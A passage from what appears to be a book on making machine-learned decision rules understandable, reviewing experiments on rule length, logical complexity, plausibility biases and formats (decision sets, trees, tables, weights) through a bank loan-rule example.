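The bank's rule has a one-word output, so most of its difficulty is in its conditions. The alien experiments are little help here. They did not vary the number of conditions in a line, because people could quickly scan the conditions for the alien's characteristics. Psychologists have studied a related limit, the number of variables a person can relate to one another at once.

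Two variables *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, income and years in a job interact if income counts for more when an applicant is new in the job. If this difference is larger for applicants without a guarantor, three variables interact. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues showed graphs of such interactions to 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading such data. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and they did no better than chance with five. The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

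This limit applies only if readers can't divide the problem into parts, and they can divide most written rules. They can check a rule with ten conditions joined by "and" one condition at a time. An officer who finds a missed payment stops there, and one who finds none can forget about payments and move on to income. In Halford's theory, people can also get around the limit by merging several variables into one chunk, but they then lose access to the relations among those variables. An officer who thinks only of "good payers" may be unable to tell an applicant whether a payment missed 13 months ago still counts.

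People's confidence fell along with their performance, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. In its statement on the experiment, the university warned that overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of a task and decide wrongly, especially under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances. The clerk who approves everyone with a clean payment record may have started using that shortcut for this reason. The experiment did not test how people act when overloaded at work.

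The logical structure of a rule also matters when the number of conditions stays the same. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, measured this with pictures of invented amoebas that differed in three or four features, such as the size and shading of the nucleus. The 215 participants were shown all the amoebas, already sorted into members and non-members of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds and then classified each one from memory. For each of the 41 types of species he tested, Feldman worked out the length of the shortest formula that defines it with "and", "or" and "not", counting every mention of a feature.

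If *a* stands for a clean record, *b* for sufficient income and *c* for enough years in the job, the two versions of the loan rule are

(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*)

*a* and (*b* or *c*)

The two-line version mentions conditions four times and the one-line version three times. Feldman measures a concept's complexity by its shortest formula, so this one has a complexity of 3 however the bank words it. Suppose another bank approves people who meet exactly one of the three conditions. Its rule also has three conditions and approves three of the eight kinds of applicant, but its shortest formula has eight mentions. Under a limit on the number of conditions, the two rules would count as equally hard.

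Feldman found that people made more errors as the shortest formula grew longer. They also did better when the smaller group of amoebas carried the label "examples" and the larger one "non-examples". Formula length and this labelling effect together explained about half of the variation in performance, which is a lot for such simple measures. People had to find the pattern themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about officers who have the rule in front of them. When Lage and colleagues gave people written rules in their pilot studies, they found no significant difference between "and" and "or".

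Feldman's count also depends on the three words he allowed in his formulas. For example, "exactly one of three conditions" is a short phrase in English but a long formula in his notation. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, point out that researchers typically assume, rather than test, which basic operations people think with. An experiment in *Quantification and the language of thought* (2009) suggests that people find it easier to reason about "all" or "some" of a set of objects than about "all" or "some" of the features of an object. If so, "exactly one of three conditions" may be harder than it sounds, because the conditions are features of one applicant. For now, a designer can use formula length to spot rules with a tangled structure, but not to predict how long people will take to apply a written rule or how many errors they will make.

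### When a learned rule made people worse

A rule that is too long may waste its readers' time and also make them perform worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), from the same line of research as the 2025 trial on circuits, reports an experiment in which one learned rule helped people play a game and another made them play worse. The paper explains this with a "cognitive window", a more exact version of Michie's human window. To fall within it, a rule has to be small enough to learn and save its readers some work.

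For the size of a rule, Ai and colleagues count how many other rules of the same length the learning program could have written. If the program has *m* templates for a line, *p* basic terms and at most *j* conditions per line, the number of possible rules with *n* lines is

*m*ⁿ × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

Ai and colleagues propose that each group of readers has a limit on the size of the space of possible rules, and that a rule from a larger space will do harm. Their experiment used four templates, two terms and at most two conditions per line, so each additional line multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are about a thousand possible rules with two lines, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. The proposal treats learning as a search through these rules, which is a bold assumption when readers have just been shown the correct one.

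The other side of the window is the cost of carrying out the rule. Ai and colleagues add up everything a person would have to consider on the way to an answer, with one point for each symbol. A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares and costs 10 points, one for the board and nine for what is in the squares. Finding a legal move on it costs 34 points:

- 12 for the question (1 for the idea of a move, 10 for the present board and 1 for the unknown next board)
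- 21 for the answer (1 for the move and 10 for each of the two boards)
- 1 for noting that the search has succeeded

They then do the same for a player who knows only how to make a move and how to recognise a win. If applying the learned rule takes at least as much work as this player's method, they expect no benefit from the rule.

To test these ideas, they disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources, so that people could not rely on experience. A program learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The rule for two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two *pairs* and your opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line with the third place still free. The rule for three moves is to make exactly one pair, let the opponent block it, and then be in a position to win in two moves. Written out in full, the three-move rule has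 seven clauses, or single logical statements, and the two-move rule has two.

Of the 90 people who took part online, Ai and colleagues compared the 58 who had scored neither very well nor very badly at the start. Half of them practised on positions with the correct moves marked, and the other half also got explanations based on the learned rules. The explanations helped with positions that take two moves to win (p = .028) but made no difference to one-move wins, where the rule saves no work. On three-move wins, the people with explanations did worse than before (p = .005), although both groups had started at the same level. Ai and colleagues think these players had learned only part of the rule.

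This is a good reason to include people without any rule in a comprehensibility test, even when there are two versions to compare. But the evidence for harm is thin. It comes from 29 people who were given explanations, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent benefit or harm. The seven-clause rule covered the hardest positions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a rule's length from the effect of its subject's difficulty. The players also had to work from memory.

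Ai and colleagues put the limit at about two clauses for online participants and four for university students. They derived these numbers from how much of the three-move strategy people could describe afterwards. Only 13 students took part. They used the limits to explain why the seven-clause rule did harm in the same experiment. A proper test would set the limit with one group of readers and use it to predict the results of another.

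The limit can also depend on what a person already knows. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, people without a programming background learned to sort objects by weight. They did better if they had first learned to merge two sorted collections, which is one step of the method. Someone who has already learned part of a long rule has less left to learn. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly argues that explanations should take account of the recipient's existing knowledge.

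### Seven, four and the reasons for a refusal

Some designers have built Miller's seven into their programs. Ai and colleagues mention a 1995 system that learned chess endgame strategies and limited each definition to seven clauses, plus or minus two. This limit would have allowed the seven-clause rule that harmed players. But readers of the alien rules in the 2019 study coped with ten lines without a significant loss of accuracy. People also classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time with trees of up to 11 leaves. A limit of seven is therefore too high for the game and lower than necessary for the other two tasks.

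Cowan's number of chunks, Halford's number of variables and the number of clauses that Ai and colleagues propose for students are all four. This agreement may be more than a coincidence, but it doesn't give a designer a maximum length for a rule, because these are counts of different things and none of them is the number of lines in a rule that someone can read while applying it.

There may be no sharp limit. Response times in the alien experiments rose with length, but they tested only lengths of 2, 5 and 10 lines, which could hardly have revealed a point at which people suddenly began to fail.

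A designer can work backwards from the time available instead. Suppose officers take 15 seconds on average with a four-line rule, and the specification allows 30. At the 2019 rates, six more lines would bring the average to about 22 seconds, and three new concepts would bring it to about 33. At the 2018 rates, six more lines would bring the average to 35 seconds or more. Because the specification requires 90% of officers to finish in time, even an average of 22 seconds may be too slow. These estimates are good enough to decide which candidates to test. The bank can then time its own officers on a few rules of different sizes and use the results to set the limit for the learning program.

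American credit rules contain a number that looks like a limit of this kind. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation that implements the act, lenders don't have to give a particular number of reasons, but more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The CFPB revised the regulation effective 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the number of reasons.

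This is advice rather than a maximum. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if there are five. A separate law on credit reports sets a maximum for a different list, the key factors that lowered a credit score. Lenders that disclose a score name up to four of these factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The commentary cites no experiment to support either number.

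The advice also limits only the letter, so a lender can use a model with hundreds of factors and still send each applicant four reasons. One method the CFPB accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

An applicant can therefore receive a short, accurate list of reasons and still not know what to do. Suppose the bank refuses someone who has missed a payment, earns $2,600 a month and has been in the same job for two years. Its letter might give three reasons: payment history, income and length of employment. That is well within the advice, but the applicant can't tell that a clean payment record and either a higher income or longer employment would be enough.

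## When a shorter rule convinces people less

Suppose payment history alone predicts repayment as well as the bank's present rule does. The bank's learning program then produces a one-condition rule that approves anyone who has missed no payment in the past year. Officers could apply this rule in seconds with hardly any mistakes. But some would not believe that a bank can lend money without asking about income, and they might override the rule or stop consulting it. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore argue that a preference for short rules, which helps a program predict well, may not suit the people who have to accept the result.

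They illustrate the problem with elephants. A trunk is enough to tell an elephant from any other animal, but a description that also mentions its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a much better picture of one. Learning programs usually look for conditions like the trunk. If a designer changes how the program scores candidate conditions, it finds longer rules that read more like descriptions. From records of 8,124 mushrooms, the two methods produced these rules, among others:

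- If the mushroom smells foul, it is poisonous.
- If the mushroom has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a stalk that is silky above the ring, it is poisonous.

The short rule covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and the long one covers 2,192, and neither covers any edible ones. The short rule is easier to apply, but Fürnkranz and colleagues thought rules like the long one looked more convincing, and they tested whether other people agreed.

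### A thousand judgments of short and long rules

The researchers assembled 158 pairs of learned rules, each with one short rule and one long one. In most pairs, the two rules had similar accuracy and covered a similar number of cases. The researchers chose topics that most people can understand but not judge reliably. People recruited online in the United States, Britain and Canada said which rule in a pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. They did not have to apply the rules or check the facts. The five experiments collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people, including 1,002 from the first experiment, which was about rule length.

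The table shows how strongly people's preference for the longer rule correlated with the difference in length. A correlation of 1 would mean that the preference always rose as the difference grew, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that length made no difference.

| What the rules predict | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | .37 |
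| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 184 | .20 |
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | .05 (not significant) |
| Ratings of a film | 32 | 160 | −.01 (not significant) |

People preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, and they did not prefer shorter rules on any topic. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules, so two or three odd-looking short rules could account for much of it. The analysis also treats all 250 judgments as independent, although they came from only 84 people, so the result looks more certain than it is. The experiment is better evidence that people don't generally prefer short rules than that they generally prefer long ones.

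### Why a longer rule might seem more believable

One proposed cause is the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to people a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to *representativeness*, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles one's picture of it. If the same is true of learned rules, a rule for identifying poisonous mushrooms should be more believable when it includes a condition that fits the reader's picture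 of one, even if that condition doesn't make the rule more accurate.

Unlike a detail added to Linda's description, which can only make the description less probable, a condition added to a rule can make its prediction more reliable. If 90% of applicants with a clean payment record repay their loans, perhaps 95% of those who also have a good income do, though the longer rule applies to fewer people. Participants did not know how accurate the rules were, so they could reasonably guess that the more specific one was more accurate, even though in most of these pairs it was not. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* makes a similar point about everyday explanations, where several arguments may rightly make a stronger case than one.

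People may also misread "and" as "or". An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes friends who aren't colleagues and colleagues who aren't friends. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) cites an experiment in which about a quarter of participants read the "and" in the Linda problem this way. A reader who makes this mistake with a rule will think that each extra condition makes it cover more cases. If this explains the preference for longer rules, the preference should disappear among people who read "and" correctly.

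To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with extra test questions about rules whose conditions could not all be true at once. The preference for longer rules about cities disappeared (τ = −.03). For mushrooms it fell only from .37 to .28, a drop that could be due to chance. But the extra questions also excluded more people, raising the share who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explaining "and" changes anyone's mind. The failures are worrying because the rules already stated that the conditions had to hold "simultaneously". A reader who misunderstands "and" will misapply a rule as well as misjudge it, which a simulation test can reveal.

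If people judge rules by representativeness, one convincing condition may also be enough to make them believe a whole rule, and a longer rule has more chances to include one. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked other people how relevant the individual conditions were, and compared the answers with the earlier preferences. For cities, preference correlated about as strongly with the relevance of a rule's most relevant condition (τ = .31) as with the average relevance of its conditions (.29). For mushrooms, people rated general properties such as cap shape, and preference correlated positively only with the relevance of the most relevant property (.27, against −.11 for the average). However, the mushroom ratings came from only 31 people, because the researchers excluded two-thirds of the participants, and there was no such effect for traffic accidents.

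*Recognition* might work in a similar way. When people have to guess which of two cities is larger, they tend to pick the one they have heard of, such as Hong Kong over Chongqing, which has about four times as many inhabitants. If recognition also affects how people judge rules, they should prefer rules that mention familiar things. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated familiarity from how central the relevant article was in Wikipedia's network of links, and found no significant correlation with preference. This measure is a rough substitute for asking people what they recognise, so the result doesn't settle the question.

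### Percentages and the number of cases behind them

Programs often print two figures next to a learned rule. *Confidence* is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions that the rule predicts correctly. *Support* is the number or share of all cases that meet the conditions and are predicted correctly. Longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support, because a program can keep adding conditions until the rule covers only a few cases that it predicts well. Readers who look at the confidence and overlook the support will therefore lean towards longer rules.

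This is what happened when Fürnkranz and colleagues showed both figures for the film rules. Preference now rose with confidence (τ = .24), which had made no difference when the figures were hidden, while support still had no detectable effect. One of the pairs shows why this matters:

- If a film is in English, its rating is bad (right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%).
- If a film is in English and came out in 2010, its rating is bad (right for 29 of 55 films, or 53%).

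For a share *p* of *n* cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The resulting ranges are 49% to 55% for the short rule and 40% to 66% for the long one. With ranges this wide, the long rule's one-point advantage is not meaningful, and the long rule could easily be worse than a coin toss.

Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing support as a count instead of a percentage, and suggest also showing an interval like the ones above. The film experiment gave the counts in full sentences, but showed no interval. The counts were not enough, though the confidence also appeared as a percentage, which may have drawn attention away from them.

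Psychologists have tested several remedies on puzzles like Linda's. In one experiment, paying people for correct answers reduced the share who committed the conjunction fallacy from 58% to 33%. Another found that payment and feedback helped only after the researchers had simplified the problem. Training in logic reduced the error but left it common. Stating the problem in frequencies instead of probabilities also reduced the error and sometimes eliminated it. Kliegr and colleagues review twenty biases and a possible remedy for each, but acknowledge that the remedies still need testing on learned rules.

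### Explanations that leave something out

People might also prefer longer rules because they reasonably suspect that a short explanation leaves something out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied explanations that tell "the whole truth" and ones that tell "nothing but the truth". Seventeen people without a computing background listened to songs that a program had chosen for them and, after each one, said why they thought the program had picked it. The program first looked for listeners with similar tastes and then had a hundred decision trees vote on each song.

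One group received a full and accurate explanation, with a sample of the trees, all 15 similar listeners and a diagram of the whole process. Its members had three of the four best scores for understanding the program. Another group saw the same trees but only five of the listeners and no diagram, and some of its members had the worst scores. A refusal letter that lists three accurate reasons without saying how they combine is also accurate but incomplete.

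A third group got the full account of the process, but with a single feature, such as loudness, in place of the trees. This group had the three lowest trust scores, and one participant couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up on the sheet. Yet its average understanding score was the second-highest of the four groups. The remaining group received a compromise, and most of its members scored poorly. With four or five people per group, these differences are only suggestive. Because the program didn't really choose songs by a single feature, the results count against describing a complicated model with a simple rule it doesn't follow, but not against using a short model.

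Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which 100 students compared pairs of decision trees and rule sets. The researchers expected the students to know more about labour agreements than about choosing contact lenses. The students rated larger models as more understandable for labour agreements and smaller models as more understandable for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps help readers who know the subject but burden those who don't. However, the survey used only one dataset of each kind, so any other difference between the two could explain the result. The explanation also doesn't fit the mushroom experiment, where people preferred longer rules about a subject that few of them could have known well.

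### Evidence that people like simple explanations

Other experiments found a strong preference for simplicity. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two others caused one each. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

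Lombrozo then told 144 other students how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases occur independently, the chance of having both of the common ones is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 67%, ten times the chance of having the single disease. Even so, 39% of students in this version chose the single disease. Across all versions, students acted as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other.

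When the two diseases together were one and a half times as likely as the single one, 61% of participants chose the single disease. In a further experiment, Lombrozo also stated how many aliens had both diseases, and only 17% chose the single one. People seem to fall back on simplicity when they would otherwise have to work out the probability themselves.

These results are compatible with the ones about mushrooms because Lombrozo counted causes, while Fürnkranz and colleagues counted conditions. Adding a disease to an explanation requires something more to be true of the alien, while adding a condition to a rule gives the reader another feature of the mushroom to check. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, found that people use simplicity and complexity to answer different questions. Their participants thought that an elf was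 more likely to have one disease than two, but that an elf with two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. The preference for a single disease was also weaker when diseases caused their symptoms only some of the time. Most learned rules similarly have exceptions. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (2019), a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strong for some arrangements of causes and effects, modest for others, and reversed in one.

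### When ease of use and acceptance conflict

Participants in the experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues did not have to classify mushrooms, so the results show which rules people find believable, but not which they can use. The participants were also not experts, which the researchers name as a limitation. Bank officers might judge loan rules quite differently, and experts sometimes reject a rule because it contradicts what they know.

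Persuasion is also a poor goal in itself, because a bad rule does more harm if people believe it. Kliegr and colleagues propose that a rule should seem as plausible as the data show it to be. The bank could test this by showing its officers some rules that hold up on new loans and some that don't. Suppose officers accept 90% of the good rules and 80% of the bad ones in one format, and 75% and 30% in another. The second format is less persuasive but much better at helping officers tell good rules from bad.

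A specification should therefore set separate requirements for accuracy, use and acceptance. Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011) similarly assess models for accuracy, comprehensibility and agreement with existing knowledge in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, with credit scoring as one of their examples. If the bank combined accuracy, use and acceptance into one score, a rule that people misapply could still score well because they find it persuasive. If several rules meet the requirements for accuracy and use, the bank can choose the one its officers find most believable.

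If only the short rule passes and officers still doubt it, the bank should first ask them why, because they may have noticed a real fault, such as approving someone who resigned yesterday. If the rule holds up, the bank can keep it short and print the supporting evidence next to it. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe work from 2003 in which medical experts found learned rules more plausible when they also saw *supporting factors*, which are facts outside the rule that differ between the groups it separates. For the one-condition loan rule, a note could show how many past applicants with a clean record repaid, and that such applicants also tend to have held their jobs longer. Officers might mistake these facts for conditions of the rule, so the test should include an applicant with a clean record and a new job.

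The bank should not add an income condition to the rule just to make it more convincing. Officers would then have one more thing to check, and the bank would turn away people with low incomes who would have repaid their loans.

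## Choosing between rules, trees, tables and weights

Once the bank has chosen the conditions in its loan rule, it has to decide how to present them to its officers. The two lines it started with are a decision set, but the bank can also write the rule as a decision tree, a *decision table* or a *scoring rule*. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions with the output for each. A scoring rule adds points for facts about a case and compares the total with a threshold. The bank can write all four to give the same decision for every applicant, but officers may find one much easier to use than another.

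### One applicant in four forms

The applicant from the first example earns $2,600 a month, has worked six years in the same job and has always paid on time. For the first line of the decision set, an officer using it checks the payment record and the income, and finds the income too low. For the second line, she checks the payment record again and then the years in the job. She approves the loan after four checks, or three if she remembers the payment record.

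In the tree, the questions come in a fixed order:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If so, refuse.
2. Otherwise, does the applicant earn at least $3,000 a month? If so, approve.
3. Otherwise, has the applicant held the same job for at least five years? If so, approve; if not, refuse.

The officer needs three checks for this applicant and only one for anyone who has missed a payment. Every question has an answer that leads directly to a decision, so this is also a fast-and-frugal tree.

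The decision table has a row for each path through the tree:

| Missed a payment in the past year? | Earns at least $3,000 a month? | Same job for at least five years? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Either | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Approve |
| No | No | No | Refuse |

An officer who goes column by column again needs three checks. The clean record rules out the top row, the low income rules out the second, and the six years in the job point to the third. If she goes row by row, she compares six cells to reach the same answer.

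Under the scoring rule, the bank gives 2 points for a clean payment record, 1 for sufficient income and 1 for enough years in the job, and it approves anyone with at least 3. This applicant scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The officer makes three checks, two additions and a comparison. She does the same work for someone who has missed a payment, unless she realises that nobody can reach 3 points without a clean record.

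Trees and tables do best on this measure. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a user study that also counted the operations each model requires. People could follow decision trees and, less well, logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts much as a scoring rule does. They consistently failed with the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or regression in the study was that large, so people may have failed because of the type of model rather than the number of operations.

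The scoring rule makes it easier to tell an applicant what would change the decision. This applicant has exactly the 3 points needed for approval, so losing any of them would mean a refusal, while a pay rise to $3,200 would give the applicant one more than needed. With the tree, an officer has to trace a new path for each possible change.

Some rules also fit one form much better than another. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least three of five conditions. A scoring rule for this gives one point per condition and sets a threshold of 3. A decision set needs ten lines, one for each way of choosing three conditions from five, and a tree needs 20 leaves. By contrast, no scoring rule with a single threshold can express the policy of the bank that approves people who meet exactly one of three conditions. Each condition alone must earn enough points to pass, so two together would also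 pass, but that bank refuses people who meet two.

Researchers call a relationship *linear* if each fact changes the output in the same direction and by the same amount whatever the other facts are. Weights describe such data compactly. Rules usually do better when the relationship is *nonlinear*, meaning that the effect of one fact depends on another.

### Why a grid can be faster to read

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, if-then rules and *oblique rules*, whose conditions are weighted sums. As Piltaver and colleagues describe the experiment, participants classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other forms,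 and afterwards voted tables the easiest to use.

The tables were *single-hit*, meaning each case matches exactly one entry, as in the loan table. In a decision set, an applicant with a clean record, a high income and a long-held job matches both lines, and a reader may wonder whether that matters.

All the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, so the experiment shows which format beginners pick up most easily. A loan officer uses the same rule for months, and practice might change the ranking. *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables* (Halverson, 1993) followed 30 undergraduates for eight weeks while they learned to write rules for expert systems. After four weeks, their tables covered cases more consistently than their if-then rules did (p < .01). After eight weeks, their if-then rules were more complete (p < .05) and more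 correct (p < .01), although the students still preferred tables. Writing a rule is a different skill from reading one, so this is only weak evidence that beginners' results may not last.

A table differs from a list of rules in both logic and layout, and an experiment on layout suggests that the grid alone saves a lot of time. For *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303. Everyone used the same 18 rules about eight features, with up to three conditions per rule. The rules came from diabetes data, but people in a pilot study had answered from intuition, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals such as calcium and made up a disease.

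One group read the rules as ordinary lines of text, in which calcium might come first in one line and third in the next. Three other groups had an *aligned* layout, with a column for each mineral and the conditions shown as text, drawings, or both. Each drawing showed the low, medium and high values as positions in a small strip, with those that satisfied the condition coloured in.

For half of the questions, people had to find a prediction from a feature, such as the most common prediction among rules that match a person with high calcium. For the others, they had to find a feature from a prediction, such as the most common magnesium value among rules that predict high risk. People took about 40 seconds per question with ordinary text. The table gives the average number of seconds that the other layouts saved.

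| Layout | From feature to prediction | From prediction to feature |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned text | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Aligned drawings | 19.4 | 11.5 |
| Aligned text and drawings | 18.6 | 9.9 |

Accuracy was within three percentage points of that for the ordinary text. Most of the time saved came from alignment, and the drawings saved about one more second on the first kind of question and four more on the second. Yuan and colleagues had expected text and drawings together to be fastest, but the extra symbols seem to have slowed people down slightly. They had also expected people to feel most confident with the familiar text, but people did not.

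*Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021), a longer account of the experiment, breaks the first kind of question into steps. The reader finds the rules that mention calcium, checks which of them match a high value, compares their predictions, and picks the most common one. In an aligned layout, the reader can do the first step by scanning one column instead of searching every line. But alignment takes more space, and it may make a single rule harder to read because its conditions can end up far apart.

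None of the questions gave people a complete case to decide. The savings are therefore good evidence that a grid helps an auditor looking for patterns across 18 rules, but much weaker evidence that it helps an officer deciding on one applicant. A two-line rule has hardly anything to search, so the bank would gain little from a grid.

The bank can choose the final form after training its model, because a program can convert one form into another. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) took if-then rules that another program had extracted from neural networks for credit scoring. They redrew the rules as decision tables and as *decision diagrams*, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. The loan tree has four leaves, two for approval and two for refusal, but as a diagram it needs only one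 of each.

### Rules and weights, in view and from memory

The earlier simulated reader, CoAX, could not handle if-then rules or counterfactual questions. The same team built another, CoXAM, that handles both, and also tested people with rules and weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes of each. They then approximated each network with a decision tree and with a list of weights. To use the weights, a reader multiplies them by the wine's or mushroom's values and adds up the results. The class depends on whether the total is above or below zero. They called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people could not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

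They first asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted the network's output and while they changed one attribute to reverse it. The students used seven strategies:

| Strategy | Form and question | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate calculation | Weights, simulation | Multiplies roughly and adds up the largest results |
| Feature attribution | Weights, simulation | Notes which values are high or low, recalls which way each one pushes, and judges the balance without arithmetic |
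| Path tracing | Tree, simulation | Compares a value with the threshold at each question and follows the branch |
| Inverse calculation | Weights, counterfactual | Works out how far the total is from zero and divides by one attribute's weight |
| Inverse feature attribution | Weights, counterfactual | Shifts an attribute that seems important until the balance feels reversed |
| Threshold crossing | Tree, counterfactual | Moves a value across a threshold, usually at the first or last question on the path |
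| Availability heuristic | Either, counterfactual | Repeats a change made for an earlier case |

One student who used inverse calculation saw that the total was 290 and the weight for a mushroom's height was 90, and concluded that the height had to decrease by a little over 3. Students couldn't do this without seeing the weights. Repeating an earlier change takes almost no effort, but the new case may need a different change.

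In the main experiment, 340 people recruited online each answered 40 simulation questions and 40 counterfactual ones, some with the explanation in view and some without. One group had trees, one had weights, and one had a random mixture. The researchers chose cases for which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so a person who applied it perfectly would score 90% on simulation. Guessing would give 50%.

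With the tree in view, people predicted the network's output correctly 74.8% of the time for wine and 78.7% for mushrooms. From memory, they got 63.9% right for both. People given weights did not do significantly worse from memory than with the weights in view.

For mushrooms, people who could see the tree did much better than people who could see the weights, at 78.7% against 65.6%. For wine, weights did better when people worked from memory, at 72.3% against 63.9%, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues report no significant advantage for weights when the explanations were in view. The wine result therefore gives a bank little reason to choose weights if its officers can look at the rule while they decide.

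The researchers offer two explanations for the difference between the datasets. The mushroom data contain more nonlinear relationships, which suit a tree, and the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. Two datasets are too few to separate these explanations. Model size made no significant difference within the range they tested, which was two or three levels for trees and three or six weights for lists.

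These percentages leave out another 300 people, nearly half of everyone who tried, who failed the screening questions about the display.

### When changing the output is harder than predicting it

On the counterfactual questions about wine, people given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people given trees 26.8%. For mushrooms, the two forms did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that counterfactual questions are harder than simulation questions, which agrees with the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues. But the percentages exaggerate the difference in difficulty, because guessing was more likely to succeed on simulation questions. Those had two possible answers, so a guess was right half the time, whereas a counterfactual question required people to pick one of six attributes and change it by enough.

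People could also fail after reading the tree correctly. Suppose the tree changes its output at an alcohol level of 11, but the network it explains does so only at 11.5. Someone who moves the level from 10.8 to 11.1 crosses the tree's threshold but not the network's, so the network's output stays the same and the answer counts as wrong. People with trees tended to make smaller changes, and simulated readers succeeded more often when they went further past the threshold. Bin Rawshan and colleagues take this as a sign that the thresholds in their explanations differed substantially from those in the networks.

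The bank avoids this problem if it uses the rule itself to make decisions. An officer who tells an applicant that five years in the same job would be enough is then correct. If the rule only imitates a neural network that makes the decisions, the same answer could be wrong, and the applicant could wait two years and still be rejected. In that case, the test should check the officer's answers against the network as well as the rule.

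### How the simulated reader trades accuracy for time

CoXAM represents a person who picks whichever strategy seems most worthwhile. The value of a strategy is

*V* = *U* − *γT*

where *U* is the probability that it gives the right answer, *T* is the expected time in seconds, and *γ* is how much accuracy the person would give up to save a second. In *T*, each item that the simulated reader looks at counts as one second, each explicit sum as two, and the time needed to weigh up the evidence comes on top.

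Weighing takes longer, and goes wrong more often, when the evidence is mixed. For a reader who adds up weights, the strength of the evidence is

*g* = |Σ*wᵢxᵢ*| / Σ|*wᵢxᵢ*|

where *wᵢ* is the weight of attribute *i* and *xᵢ* its value. If two attributes contribute 6 and 5, all the evidence points the same way and *g* is 1. If they contribute 6 and −5, *g* is only 1/11. The probability of choosing the side that the evidence favours is

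1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*ag*/*ν*²))

where *a* is the effort the reader puts in and *ν* is the noise in the reader's thinking. With both set to 1, the reader is right about 88% of the time when the contributions are 6 and 5, but only about 55% of the time when they are 6 and −5. More effort improves the odds and takes longer. One of the students had the same difficulty and said that it was hard to decide when the total came close to zero.

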